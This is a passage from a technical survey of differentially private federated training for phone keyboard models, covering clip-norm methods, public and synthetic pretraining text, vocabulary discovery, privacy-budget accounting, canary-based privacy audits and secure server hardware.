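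Most of this work provides little evidence about protecting phone users, as the settings of four papers from 2026 show. Of these, *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (Luque, López and Sant, 2026) is about speech recognition, and *DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is about how to choose the clip norm.

| Study | What the experiments protect | Clients | Underlying model | Privacy budget |
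| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | One example | 20 for language tasks | RoBERTa-Base, about 125 million parameters | ε = 1 to 3, δ = 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ |
| Tran and colleagues | One example | 6 | RoBERTa-large, about 355 million | ε = 3 to 9, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
| Luque and colleagues | One speaker | 316 | Speech models with language components of 1.1 to 3 billion | z = 0.1, no ε given |
| Mehmood and colleagues | One client | 1,000 | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion, and Qwen3, 4 billion | ε = 2 to 8, δ = 10⁻⁵ |

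Liu and colleagues reached 82.4% accuracy at ε = 1 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 79.9% for ordinary adapters. But each client had roughly 20,000 training examples, so a guarantee for one example provides almost no guarantee for the client as a whole. Tran and colleagues prove a client-level guarantee as well but don't test it. With only six clients, the noise needed to hide one client's contribution would also obscure what the model could learn from the other five.

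Luque and colleagues clip each speaker's whole update but add very little noise. With z = 0.1, a single contribution gives ρ = 50, or an ε of about 98 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and each speaker took part in an average of 12 rounds.

Their comparison of clipping methods is still useful. In one model, updates to the language component were about ten times larger than those to the audio component. Flat clipping gave a word error rate of 19.6%, compared with 18.4% without privacy. Giving every adapter matrix an equal share of the clip norm raised the error rate to 99%, while setting a separate limit for each component gave 19.9%.

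### DP-LAC

DP-LAC sets the clip norm ζ automatically for user-level fine-tuning. Gboard's adaptive clipping follows the typical length of the updates, whereas DP-LAC follows the model's progress:

1. In the first round, each selected client trains on its own data and tries several clip norms with simulated noise. It picks the one that brings the error closest to the error without clipping or noise.
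2. The client reports only which of 27 preset values is nearest to its choice. The server adds noise to the counts and starts with the most popular value.
3. After each round, the server measures the model's error v on public data. It then sets ζ_t = ζ_{t−1} · min(1, v_{t−1}/v_{t−2}).

As long as the error keeps falling, the clip norm shrinks in proportion to it, so halving the error also halves the noise. Measuring the error on public data uses none of the privacy budget.

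Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on TinyLlama with rank-8 adapters. The adapters have about a million parameters, fewer than a Gboard model. The table gives accuracy on movie-review sentiment (SST-2), matching questions with answers (QNLI) and MNLI. For each older method, the team used part of the privacy budget for tuning.

| Test and budget | Best older method | DP-LAC | No privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
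| SST-2, ε = 2 | 57.9% | 67.7% | 92.3% |
| SST-2, ε = 8 | 83.5% | 86.4% | 92.3% |
| QNLI, ε = 2 | 57.1% | 59.1% | 83.2% |
| QNLI, ε = 8 | 68.3% | 67.9% | 83.2% |
| MNLI, ε = 4 | 43.2% | 46.3% | 76.6% |

The reported average improvement of 6.6% is relative and corresponds to about four percentage points. The results also varied widely between the three runs of each experiment. For SST-2 at ε = 2, the confidence interval extends down to 56.5%.

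Random guessing would score about 50% on the first two tests and 33% on MNLI, so privacy still greatly reduces accuracy. The main reason may be that 1,000 clients are too few to dilute the noise. The size of the adapters is unlikely to be the main reason, since Gboard trains more parameters with more noise.

In five of the seven settings tested, DP-LAC did better starting from ζ = 8 than from its automatically chosen value. Steadily shrinking the clip norm seems to help more than choosing the starting value automatically.

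That shrinking depends on suitable public data. In the experiments, the server used each benchmark's own validation set, which matches the clients' data unusually well. Mehmood and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the error from clients' data instead, which uses a third of the privacy budget. At ε = 2 on SST-2, its accuracy fell to 55.0%, below the 57.9% of a tuned, fixed clip norm.

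## 2023 to 2026: what public data and synthetic text add

Instead of starting private training from random parameters, a developer can first train the model on public text, which uses none of the privacy budget, and then use the private rounds for what the model can learn only from users' typing. Google has done this for Gboard since 2023 and later used large language models to write pretraining text that resembles phone messages. Other researchers want to replace on-device training entirely with training on synthetic text that the devices help select.

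### Fewer rounds, fewer contributions

A better starting point reduces the privacy loss because the model reaches its target accuracy in fewer rounds, so each phone contributes less often. The American model of 2023 used tree aggregation with z = 7 and a minimum separation of 371 rounds. With those settings, cutting training from 1,100 rounds to 600 lowers the maximum number of contributions per phone from three to two, which reduces ρ from about 0.42 to about 0.22 and ε from about 6.6 to about 4.8 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

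Xu and colleagues pretrained a model for each Gboard language on the multilingual version of C4, a public collection of web pages. For British English, pretraining saved about 1,000 private rounds at the same noise multiplier. The certified British model trained for 980 rounds, so without pretraining it might have needed about twice as many.

Beyond some point, more pretraining no longer improved the final model, so the team used only half of C4. Accuracy sometimes fell in the first few rounds of private training. Pretraining is also why the newer Gboard models have separate input and output embeddings, which make them larger.

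### Learning from a larger model

In *Can Public Large Language Models Help Private Cross-device Federated Learning?* (2023), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested how a large model could make pretraining more efficient. They trained with DP-FTRL on the StackOverflow benchmark, using the same number of rounds, cohort size and noise as two of Kairouz and colleagues' runs (ε = 1.77 and ε = 18.71 at δ = 10⁻⁶). The public text was a news-like part of C4.

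The team first replaced the usual word list with the tokenizer of LaMDA, a Google language model, which splits text using a set of about 32,000 word fragments. This improved accuracy, left no word outside the vocabulary, and avoided building a word list from private text. A larger list of whole words slightly reduced accuracy under differential privacy.

The team then used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. For each position in a public text, a LaMDA model with two billion parameters scored the possible next fragments, and they stored the ten highest scores. The small model learned to predict both the actual next fragment and LaMDA's scores, which showed which other fragments were plausible.

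Finally, the team selected public text that resembled the private text:

1. Train the small model privately for 800 rounds.
2. Score every public text by adding the log-probabilities that the small private model and LaMDA give it.
3. Keep the top 0.08% and train the small model on it, with distillation.
4. Train privately for the remaining 800 rounds.

The selection costs no extra privacy, because the small model already has a guarantee when it scores the public text.

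Wang and colleagues use a short calculation to justify adding the two scores. LaMDA's estimate of how likely a text is in the private data has a squared error of d², because public and private text differ. The small model's estimate has an expected squared error of σ², because of noise and limited data. If the small model's errors average out to zero, the mean of the two estimates has an expected squared error of (d² + σ²)/4. This is lower than both d² and σ² as long as each is less than three times the other.

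The table gives test accuracy for an LSTM and a small Transformer. Accuracy here is measured on word fragments, so it is not comparable with the word accuracies in earlier sections.

| Public training | Share of public text | LSTM, ε = 1.77 | LSTM, ε = 18.71 | Transformer, ε = 1.77 | Transformer, ε = 18.71 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 20.68% | 28.87% | 23.98% | 28.29% |
| Before private training | 100% | 28.01% | 30.70% | 28.05% | 30.10% |
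| Before, with distillation | 1% | 28.68% | 31.13% | 27.75% | 30.19% |
| Before, with distillation | 0.08% | 26.18% | 29.53% | 25.31% | 29.36% |
| Halfway, with distillation and selection | 0.08% | 28.01% | 30.63% | 27.17% | 29.83% |

Public text helped most under the stronger privacy guarantee, where the LSTM gained as much as eight percentage points. The gain at ε = 18.71 is less certain because, without public training, the paper reports 28.87% for the LSTM on the test set but 24.45% on the development set, a far larger gap than in its other settings.

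Distillation and selection mainly saved computation. Pretraining on the full collection took over a week on one graphics processor, compared with about a day for the 1% sample and a few hours for the selected 0.08%. The last figure excludes the time both models need to score the whole collection. Part of the selected text's advantage came from timing, since even randomly chosen text did better when used halfway through than at the start.

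Leaving LaMDA's score out of the selection lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 28.01% to 27.77% at ε = 1.77 and made almost no difference at ε = 18.71. This fits the calculation, since LaMDA's score adds less when the private model is less noisy.

### Keyboard text written by a large model

Web pages don't read much like phone messages. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, used Google's PaLM 2-S to narrow this gap without access to anyone's typing. They produced three kinds of text:

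- **Filtered web text.** The model judged whether people were likely to discuss each C4 text's topic on their phones. This kept 136 of 782 gigabytes.
- **Invented chats.** The prompt described a person's age and gender, the chat app, the time and the day. The model first listed people whom such a person might message, then topics, and then wrote about 30 million conversations.
- **Converted articles.** The model turned a fifth of the filtered web texts into about 10 million conversations.

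The invented chats contained only 79.3% of the keyboard's 30,000 vocabulary words, and the model cannot learn about a word in pretraining if the data doesn't include it. Adding the converted articles raised the chat data's coverage to 99.0%.

The team pretrained Gboard models with about six million parameters on each collection and measured their accuracy on users' phones before any private training:

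| Pretraining text | United States | India |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 11.82% | 4.41% |
| Filtered C4 | 14.25% | 4.91% |
| Chats, invented and converted | 13.08% | 4.01% |
| All synthetic and filtered text | 14.52% | 5.25% |

The combined text outperformed C4 by a relative 22.8% in the United States and 19.0% in India. Most of the US gain came from filtering rather than from the newly written chats.

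During private training, the American model reached 17% accuracy after about 600 rounds, compared with about 1,100 for the model pretrained on C4. In India the two models performed about equally well. For the live test, the team trained both models of each pair for the same number of rounds, so the improvement raised quality instead of lowering ε. American users modified 0.64% fewer words and typed 0.11% more words per minute. In India the improvements were only 0.05% and 0.04%.

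A privately trained model can then improve the synthetic text. Wu and colleagues kept a text only if a model gave it at least as high a probability after private training as before, and if it met two other quality conditions. This left 32 of 166 gigabytes, but a new model pretrained on this smaller set reached 15.09% in the United States, up from 14.52%. The filter kept about half of the chats but only an eighth of the web text, which suggests that the chats were closer to real typing despite their narrow vocabulary.

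Google has extended this idea to the large model behind Gboard's proofreading feature. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) describes how a large model adds typical mistakes to synthetic sentences to create pairs of incorrect and correct text. A second model gives more weight to pairs that resemble real use. It uses scores from a small, privately trained keyboard model and learns from the results of a few live tests. Xu and Zhang report that the reweighted text improved the proofreading model, but don't say by how much. They write that private training on user data is "still critical" for launching the small models.

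### Synthetic text instead of training on phones

The methods so far prepare a model for private training on devices. Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *PrE-Text*, proposed to skip that training. Their method works as follows:

1. The server collects up to 2,048 public texts and sends each device their embeddings, which here are lists of 384 numbers that represent a text's meaning.
2. For each of its own texts, the device votes for the nearest candidate. It adds a share of noise to its vote counts, and secure aggregation shows the server only the totals.
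3. The server drops candidates with few votes. It then makes variations of the popular ones by hiding some words and letting a language model fill the gaps.
4. After 11 rounds of voting, a larger model, LLaMA-2-7B, writes two million texts in the style of the winners. The server trains the final model on them.

Private data enters only through the votes, so each round adds noise to 2,048 numbers rather than to the 82 million parameters of the model that Hou and colleagues trained. For the same clip norm and noise multiplier, the Euclidean norm of the noise vector is about 200 times smaller.

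*Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPri, a method that also learns from the unpopular texts. On the server, a large model, LLaMA-3-8B, writes ten answers to each of 1,800 prompts. Each device scores all 18,000 answers by their average similarity to its own texts, then clips the vector of scores to norm 1 before adding noise. For each prompt, the server pairs the highest-scoring answer with the fifth-highest and trains the large model to prefer the higher-scoring one. The server uses the fifth-highest because noise could easily swap the top two, while the lowest-scoring answer would be so unlike the private text that the model would learn little from the comparison.

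Both papers trained DistilGPT2, an 82-million-parameter model, and compared the results with simulated private on-device training. The table shows next-token accuracy at δ = 3 × 10⁻⁶.

| Method and private text | Clients | ε | No private data | On-device DP-FTRL | Synthetic text | No privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PrE-Text, job-related web text | 1,250 | 1.29 | 70.2% | 70.3% | 71.8% | 73.0% |
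| PrE-Text, technical questions | 1,250 | 1.29 | 63.3% | 64.5% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| POPri, biology abstracts | 57,000 | 1 | 60.6% | 61.8% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
| POPri, parliamentary speeches | 134,000 | 1 | 68.4% | 69.1% | 71.3% | 74.5% |

Synthetic text performed better in every comparison, including those at ε = 7.58 for PrE-Text and ε = 7 for POPri. On the biology abstracts, POPri closed 68% of the gap between using no private data and using private data without privacy protection, compared with 10% for on-device training. The conference version of *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* gives 58% for POPri and 3% for on-device training, so the exact sizes of these gains are unsettled.

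These comparisons are poor evidence about keyboards, partly because the on-device models started from a worse model. In the PrE-Text experiments, they started from a model fine-tuned on ordinary web text. The "no private data" model was also trained on text generated by LLaMA-2, which was enough for it to nearly match the on-device models on the job-related text. On-device training could also start from a model trained on such text, as it does in Gboard.

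The number of clients also matters. An 82-million-parameter model with 1,250 clients is close to the worst case for noisy on-device training, whereas Gboard trains a model less than a tenth that size with 6,500 phones in every round. In the POPri experiments, raising ε from 1 to 7 barely changed the accuracy of any method. If noise had been the main obstacle to on-device training, the weaker privacy guarantee should have improved its accuracy, so the training settings may have limited it.

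The savings for devices also depend on the size of the model. Sending DistilGPT2 takes 82 million numbers in each direction per round. With PrE-Text, a device downloads about 800,000 numbers and uploads at most 2,048. With POPri, it downloads about seven million and uploads about 18,000. For a Gboard model with 6.4 million parameters, POPri's download would be larger than the model, although its upload would still be far smaller. POPri also used nearly four hours of GPU time on the server per round.

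A more basic weakness is that devices can choose only among texts the large model can write. If the model writes only English and a user types in Spanish, the user's device has only irrelevant texts to score. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this in the POPri paper and note that direct private training does not have the problem.

*MAPLE* (Chien, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a milder form of this problem. Its method uses a tenth of the privacy budget (measured in ρ) to make a noisy table of the private texts' properties, such as their subject, and combines the table with 50 donated examples to write better first candidates. It did better than an earlier voting method at ε = 1, 2 and 4. But it assumes that one organisation holds all the text, and it protects single records (about 29,000 and 8,400 in the experiments). The paper therefore has no client count and no comparison with on-device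 training. *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* studies text spread over several organisations rather than phones, where some of the organisations lack the resources to train a large model. Google has since moved some private text generation into secure server hardware.

### Finding new words

Neither pretraining nor private training can add a missing word to a keyboard's vocabulary. Public sources can supply some missing words. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) reports that a word list from Spain's language academy helped reduce the share of unknown words in Spanish by 7.3%. But new slang and unusual spellings appear first in what people type.

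*Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that finds words missing from the keyboard's vocabulary one character at a time. If "COV" is already known to be a common beginning, a phone whose owner typed "COVID-19" votes only for "COVI". To hide its vote, the phone sends a random set of possible beginnings. With the production settings, the set has up to 46 members and includes the true one about half the time. The server keeps the 10,000 most popular beginnings and asks a new group of 500,000 users for the next character. Two passes of 15 steps each involved 15 million users.

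For American English, the words found this way made up 16.8% of the unknown words a test group typed. They included "dragonborn" and "srry". A word that appeared fewer than 45 times in the users' contributions had at most a 5% chance of being released.

The guarantee is ε = 10 against a server that inspects single votes, and ε = 0.315 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the combined result. Both values apply to one contributed word, not to everything a user contributes. Each user could contribute up to 60 words, and even a tight version of the group privacy rule gives ε ≈ 19 and a δ of about 4% for all 60. The guarantee of ε = 0.315 therefore covers far less than Gboard's training guarantees, although it looks much stronger. Sun and colleagues list user-level protection as future work.

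Finding words and training the model have separate privacy budgets because they are different computations on people's text. The training guarantee covers a fixed list of parameters for a given vocabulary. If the word list came from private text without protection, it could reveal a rare name no matter how much noise was added during training. Someone whose text is used in both computations incurs both privacy losses, but the two published ε values can't simply be added, because one guarantee protects a word and the other protects a device.

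Using a public tokenizer, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids the extra overhead, but the tokenizer may fit the private text badly. Bagdasaryan, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning*, found that a tokenizer built from mismatched public data increased perplexity by about 20%.

*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes a newer word-discovery system with a privacy guarantee of ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week. The system relies on secure server hardware and found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

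### The dispute over public data

All of this work assumes that public text needs no privacy protection. *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) argues that text anyone can read may still be sensitive. People post a phone number for one purpose and don't expect a model to repeat it elsewhere. They may also post private facts about others without asking. Private fine-tuning doesn't protect the pretraining data. If a model described as private leaks someone's address from a web page, the only defense is that the page was assumed not to need protection. Tramèr and colleagues fear that such cases would damage trust in differential privacy.

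They also argue that the usual benchmarks overstate how much public pretraining helps. On ImageNet, a large image collection, private training from scratch reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while pretraining on four billion web images gave 86.8% at ε = 1. But the "private" images in such tests often resemble the public ones. Every category in CIFAR-10, for example, also appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has little left to learn from the private data. Sensitive data, such as medical records, may be unlike anything on the web.

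Their last concern is that the largest pretrained models don't fit on phones, so using them means sending private text to a company's servers. They suggest distilling large models into small ones, which Wang and colleagues did.

On the benchmarks, *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (2023) replies that pretraining can help even when the public and private tasks differ greatly, as long as they share some underlying structure. The survey *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) also notes that the public data need not come from the same distribution as the private data.

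For keyboards, the Gboard results are a stronger answer to Tramèr and colleagues, because Google measured the gains on real typing. But the results also partly support their criticism, since the same synthetic text helped much less in India. Research benchmarks vary in how well they avoid overlap with a model's training data. Three of the four private datasets in the PrE-Text paper came from C4 itself, whereas the POPri team used only speeches and abstracts published after LLaMA-3's training data ended.

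Researchers have answered the objection about sensitive web text less fully. Wu and colleagues call large models public because their training data contains no typing from Gboard, and they treat the privacy of web text as a separate topic. Xu and Zhang describe filters for personal information and the option to inspect synthetic text before using it. These steps reduce the risk but provide no differential privacy guarantee. A Gboard user's guarantee covers what they typed on the phone, but not what they or anyone else has written about them on the web.

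## 2022 to 2026: what a reported guarantee covers, and attempts to test it

The Spanish model that Google trained for Gboard in 2023 has a guarantee of ρ = 0.35, or ε = 5.37 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. These figures apply to one device and one training run, so they are higher for someone who types on two devices or whose phone has helped train several models. They also limit what even the best-informed attacker imaginable could learn, so since 2022 researchers have added artificial clients to training runs to measure what weaker attackers can learn.

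### The conditions behind one number

Xu and colleagues list the conditions for their 2023 models in an appendix:

| Condition | What it means for a user |
| --- | --- |
| The operator runs the mechanism correctly | A dishonest or faulty server makes the guarantee worthless. |
| The unit is a device | The guarantee covers everyone who types on a shared tablet, but a person with two devices gets less protection. |
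| Neighbouring datasets differ by zeroing out a device | ρ limits what an attacker can learn about whether a device contributed. If the attacker knows that it did and wants to tell which of two texts it held, ρ is four times as large. |
| Devices are "well-behaved" | A phone that ignores its timer weakens its own protection but nobody else's. |
| The guarantee is for a single training run | Every other model trained on the same phone adds to the total. |
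| Tuning, the choice of the final checkpoint and live tests are free | These steps use people's data without adding to ρ. |

Leaving tuning out of the reported guarantee matters most for the few phones that take part in it. If the 500-phone runs that estimate the clip norm have as little noise as the 500-phone comparison runs described earlier, a phone could have a ρ of about 19 from joining a single round. But 1,900 rounds of that size would reach less than a quarter of Spain's 4.21 million devices, and only a few settings carry over from tuning to the final model.

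Choosing a checkpoint probably leaks very little. The guarantee already covers every intermediate model, so only the choice itself can reveal more, and picking one of 16 checkpoints reveals at most four bits.

Google has published its core training code, though users of these models had no way to check that the server was running it.

### Two devices, several models

Xu and colleagues note that group privacy can extend the guarantee to someone with several devices, but they don't calculate the resulting guarantee. Suppose a person's phone and tablet both contribute. Their timers are independent, so both devices can join the same round. Together they can change the sum of the updates by 2ζ instead of ζ. This quadruples ρ, which is proportional to the squared sensitivity. With three devices, ρ can be nine times as large.

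The increase is smaller if the devices join different rounds. On the eight-round tree described earlier, two devices have a combined squared sensitivity of 16 if they join the same round and 10 to 14 if they join different rounds.

For the Spanish model, the worst-case ρ for a user with two devices is about 1.39. McMahan and colleagues published a Mexican model with the same ρ, which they convert to ε = 11.58. A second device can therefore slightly more than double ε.

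Successive models also add up. Each training run draws fresh noise, so the ρ values of separate runs can simply be summed. Google has published these guarantees for models trained on phones in Spain:

| Model | ρ |
| --- | --- |
| Next word, 2022 | 0.81 |
| Next word, 2023 | 0.35 |
| Next word with secure aggregation, 2023 | 0.52 |
| Re-ranking of candidate words, 2023 | 0.89 |
| Re-ranking of candidate words, trained with BLT | 0.202 |
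| Total | 2.77 |

The total corresponds to ε ≈ 17.3 and is slightly above the 2020 US census's zCDP value of 2.63, which Google uses as a yardstick for single models. The two BandMF runs described earlier would add another 0.53 to the total.

Google publishes a privacy budget for each model but not the total for a person whose phone helped train several. Few people will have reached the total in the table, because their phone would have had to contribute as often as the rules allow in all five runs. A message typed in 2022 may also have been gone from the phone's training data by the later runs. But an address or nickname that someone types every week could have been in the training data for all five.

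Releasing a new model with a stronger guarantee does not undo an older release either. Brazil's 2023 next-word model had ρ = 0.45. Its successor, with ε = 0.994, adds only about 0.014 to ρ, but anyone who kept a copy of the older model can still attack it.

### How much an ε of 9 promises

The guide *How to DP-fy ML* calls guarantees with ε up to 1 strong (Tier 1) and those with ε up to about 10 reasonable (Tier 2). Tier 3 requires only a finite ε. Xu and Zhang place the 2022 Spanish model in Tier 2 and the Brazilian model with ε = 0.994 in Tier 1. The boundary at 10 reflects common practice in machine learning, not a point at which harm begins.

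Critics can point out that a Tier 2 guarantee still lets an attacker learn a lot about who took part. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) note in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* that at ε = 5, an attacker who is 10% sure that someone took part can become 94% sure. At ε = 9, the attacker can become 99.9% sure. Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock (2022) write in *CANIFE* that large budgets often give "vacuous guarantees" against attacks of this kind.

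But such extreme outcomes are rare with Gaussian noise. Even an attacker who knows everyone else's data must tell apart two normal distributions whose means are √(2ρ) standard deviations apart. If the person is equally likely to have taken part or not, the attacker's best guess is right with probability Φ(√(ρ/2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

| Case | ρ | ε | Tier | Best possible guess is right |
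| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil, BLT with the larger cohort | 0.014 | 0.98 | 1 | 53% |
| Spain, 2023 | 0.35 | 5.37 | 2 | 66% |
| Spain, 2022 | 0.81 | 8.9 | 2 | 74% |
| Spain, 2023, person with two devices | 1.39 | 11.58 | 3 | 80% |
| Portugal, 2023 | 1.86 | 13.69 | 3 | 83% |
| Spain, all five models | 2.77 | 17.3 | 3 | 88% |

The attacker does even worse when false accusations must be rare. At ρ = 0.81, an attacker who wrongly accuses only one non-participant in a thousand can identify about 3.5% of participants. On its own, the definition with ε = 8.9 would allow the attacker to identify all of them.

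Real attackers also know far less than the attacker the guarantee assumes, who has everyone else's text and every intermediate model. McMahan and Thakurta argue that training with even a very large ρ is a substantial step forward, because it limits how much any one user can affect the model and makes the guarantee easier to strengthen later.

The proof doesn't show how much extra protection an attacker's ignorance provides. That protection could disappear if someone invents a better attack, so researchers have tried to measure it.

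### Turning an attack into a bound

In the 2020 audit of Gboard's Spanish model, researchers planted secret phrases and checked whether the model had memorised them. Newer audits use whole planted clients, also called canaries, and produce a number comparable with ε. The auditor includes some canaries in training, leaves others out, and then uses an attack to guess which ones took part.

Let TPR be the share of included canaries that the attack detects, and FPR the share of absent canaries that it wrongly reports as included. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore

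ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

The same argument applied to the attack's "absent" guesses gives another lower bound, and the auditor keeps the larger of the two. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of a method for generating synthetic data, also allows for chance. It fixes the attack's decision rule before the final trials, then replaces TPR with the lower end of its confidence interval and FPR with the upper end of its own.

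If an attack detects 500 of 1,000 included canaries and wrongly reports 10 of 1,000 absent ones, the raw rates give ε ≥ 3.9. Using confidence limits on those rates lowers the bound to about 3.2.

The number of trials also limits what an audit can show. To demonstrate an ε of 9, an attack would need to detect nearly every included canary with no false alarms among about 24,000 absent ones. Running that many trials is impractical if each needs its own training run, so newer audits get many trials from one run.

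### CANIFE: a rogue phone with a crafted example

Maddock and colleagues assumed an honest server and one rogue client. The client can choose its training data but can't alter the update computed from it, and it sees only the noisy sum of all updates. Their attack works as follows:

1. The rogue client uses public data to simulate other clients' updates to the current model.
2. It adjusts a training example until the example's gradient is about as long as the clip norm and nearly at right angles to the simulated updates. For text, the result is mostly gibberish.
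3. The server freezes the model and runs 100 mock rounds, each of which includes the canary with probability one half.
4. For each round, the attack calculates the dot product of the noisy sum and the canary's update. The result is near zero on average if the canary was absent and clearly positive if it took part.

The team tested two small LSTMs, with about 272,000 and 820,000 parameters, and an image model with 11 million. They trained each model at theoretical ε values of 10, 30 and 50. In the runs with ε = 50, the measured ε for a single round was four to five times lower than the theoretical value. For the image model, the measured ε for the whole run was about 6.

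Several features of the method lower its estimates of ε. With 100 trials, the measured ε for one round cannot exceed 3.89, even if the attack is perfect. The crafted example is at right angles to simulated updates, but not necessarily to real ones. To extend the single-round results to a whole run, Maddock and colleagues also assumed that clients are sampled at random, which isn't the case with phones.

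### A thousand random clients in one run

Andrew and colleagues found that an auditor can use random canaries instead of crafting them. In a space with millions of dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to any other. The cosine of the angle between a random canary and a model trained without it is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters. For 4.1 million parameters, that is about 0.0005.

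Researchers added 1,000 artificial clients, called canaries, to a StackOverflow training run with 341,000 real users. Whenever a canary took part, it sent its own fixed random vector, scaled to the clip norm. After training, the researchers measured the cosine between each canary's vector and the final model, fitted a normal curve to the results, and calculated ε by comparing this curve with the one for canaries left out of training. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

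The model was an LSTM trained for 2,048 rounds with independent noise and 167 clients per round, and each client took part once. The team also tested a stronger attacker who sees the update in every round and looks for the one most similar to the canary. The table gives estimates of ε, with 95% lower bounds in brackets.

| Noise multiplier z | Theoretical ε | Attacker sees every update | Attacker sees only the final model |
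| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | infinite | 45,800 (6.24) | 4.60 (2.88) |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 (6.24) | 1.97 (1.11) |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 (5.05) | 1.18 (0.69) |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 (0.41) | 0.57 (0.31) |

In the second row, the estimate of 382 is above the theoretical limit of 300. This does not show a fault in the training, because the estimate comes from extending the fitted curves far beyond the data. Only the lower bound could contradict that limit, and with 1,000 canaries it cannot exceed 6.24.

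The low values for the final model are encouraging, and Xu and Zhang cite audits like this as a sign that private models may leak less than their guarantees allow. But the result depends on the type of noise. Independent noise with z = 0.0496 adds up over 2,048 rounds to about 2.2 clip norms in any one direction, which largely hides a single contribution of one clip norm.

Gboard uses correlated noise, which is designed to prevent this build-up. Ignoring momentum, with independent noise the signal-to-noise ratio is about 45 times lower for an attacker who sees only the final model than for one who sees every update and knows which round to check. With tree aggregation, it is only about 3.5 times lower. The low values in the last column therefore can't be assumed to apply to Gboard.

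Gboard also sends its intermediate models to thousands of phones, so an attacker with several phones could collect some of them. Andrew and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that an attacker sees only the final model when training takes place in a data centre, or when secure hardware hides the model from the phones that train it.

The method makes no assumption about when clients take part. A company could replace the updates of a small share of phones with canaries, and the audit would reflect how often phones actually return. In the experiments, the estimates rose sharply when each canary took part two, four or eight times.

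Andrew and colleagues also compared their method with CANIFE on a small image model with a theoretical ε of 34.5. CANIFE gave an estimate of 0.88, which was too low because a direct attack gave an average lower bound of 1.82. Their own method gave 6.8, but they could not rule out that this was too high.

### When an audit finds something

The strongest recent one-run audit tests privacy for single examples rather than users. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, trained an image model on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD and planted 5,000 canaries. Each canary's gradient had a single non-zero entry, as large as the clip norm. The auditor saw every noisy gradient and added up each canary's entry over all 2,500 steps. Agrawal and colleagues fitted normal curves to these totals, whereas earlier one-run audits turned each total into a yes-or-no guess, which discards information.

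They then deliberately introduced three errors into training while still claiming ε = 8. The table compares their lower bounds with those from two earlier methods, one by Steinke and colleagues and one by Mahloujifar and colleagues.

| Training | True ε | Steinke | Mahloujifar | Agrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the actual clip norm | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
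| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Sampling rate twice the stated one | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that a lower bound above the claimed ε is evidence that the training violates its guarantee. The new audit detected all three errors, Mahloujifar and colleagues' method detected two, and Steinke and colleagues' method detected none. A bound above the claimed ε can still be a false alarm, by chance or because the audit's assumptions fail. For example, Agrawal and colleagues assume that real training data adds nothing to the canary's entry, and they checked this assumption against simulations.

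A low value is much weaker evidence. In the first row, three audits of equally private training give bounds between 3.33 and 6.65, so the differences reflect the strength of the audits. In the second row, the weakest audit measured 5.54, below the claimed 8, although the true ε was 22. Andrew and colleagues warn that their own estimate is not a formal bound. They compare relying on it to trusting the cryptographic function SHA-3, which has no security proof but has withstood years of expert attacks. Audits of federated training have had far less scrutiny.

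Agrawal and colleagues also audited DP-FTRL with tree aggregation and other matrix factorizations. A contribution in round t affects the noisy matrix CX through column t of C, so they combine the noisy rows using that column's entries as weights. This uses evidence from every row the contribution affected. Andrew and colleagues' method uses only the most revealing round, and Agrawal and colleagues report a clear advantage over it.

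However, each of their canaries joins only one round, while a Gboard phone may join several. An audit with single-round canaries would have missed the 2021 accounting error in DP-FTRL, which concerned repeated contributions. To catch such an error, canaries would have to rejoin training as early and as often as the participation limits allow.

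## 2024 to 2026: private training inside secure server hardware

In September 2026, Daly and colleagues reported a system that lets outsiders check which training program Google's servers run. Phones now upload encrypted training text instead of computing model updates. Only a program that Google has published can decrypt the text, and it does so inside server hardware that hides the text from Google. The system also spaces out each phone's contributions better, which helped cut the ρ of an English model to about a third of its earlier value with no clear change in typing quality.

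### Secure hardware and Meta's Papaya

A trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts the memory of a running program, so the machine's operators can't read it. It also proves to outsiders which program is running. *SNPGuard* (2024) describes how AMD's version, SEV-SNP, does this. A security processor gives each virtual machine its own encryption key, and it signs reports about that virtual machine's software with a key derived from secrets in the chip's fuses. Each report contains a digest, a short fingerprint of the software. Anyone can build the published code, compute its digest and compare it with the one in the report.

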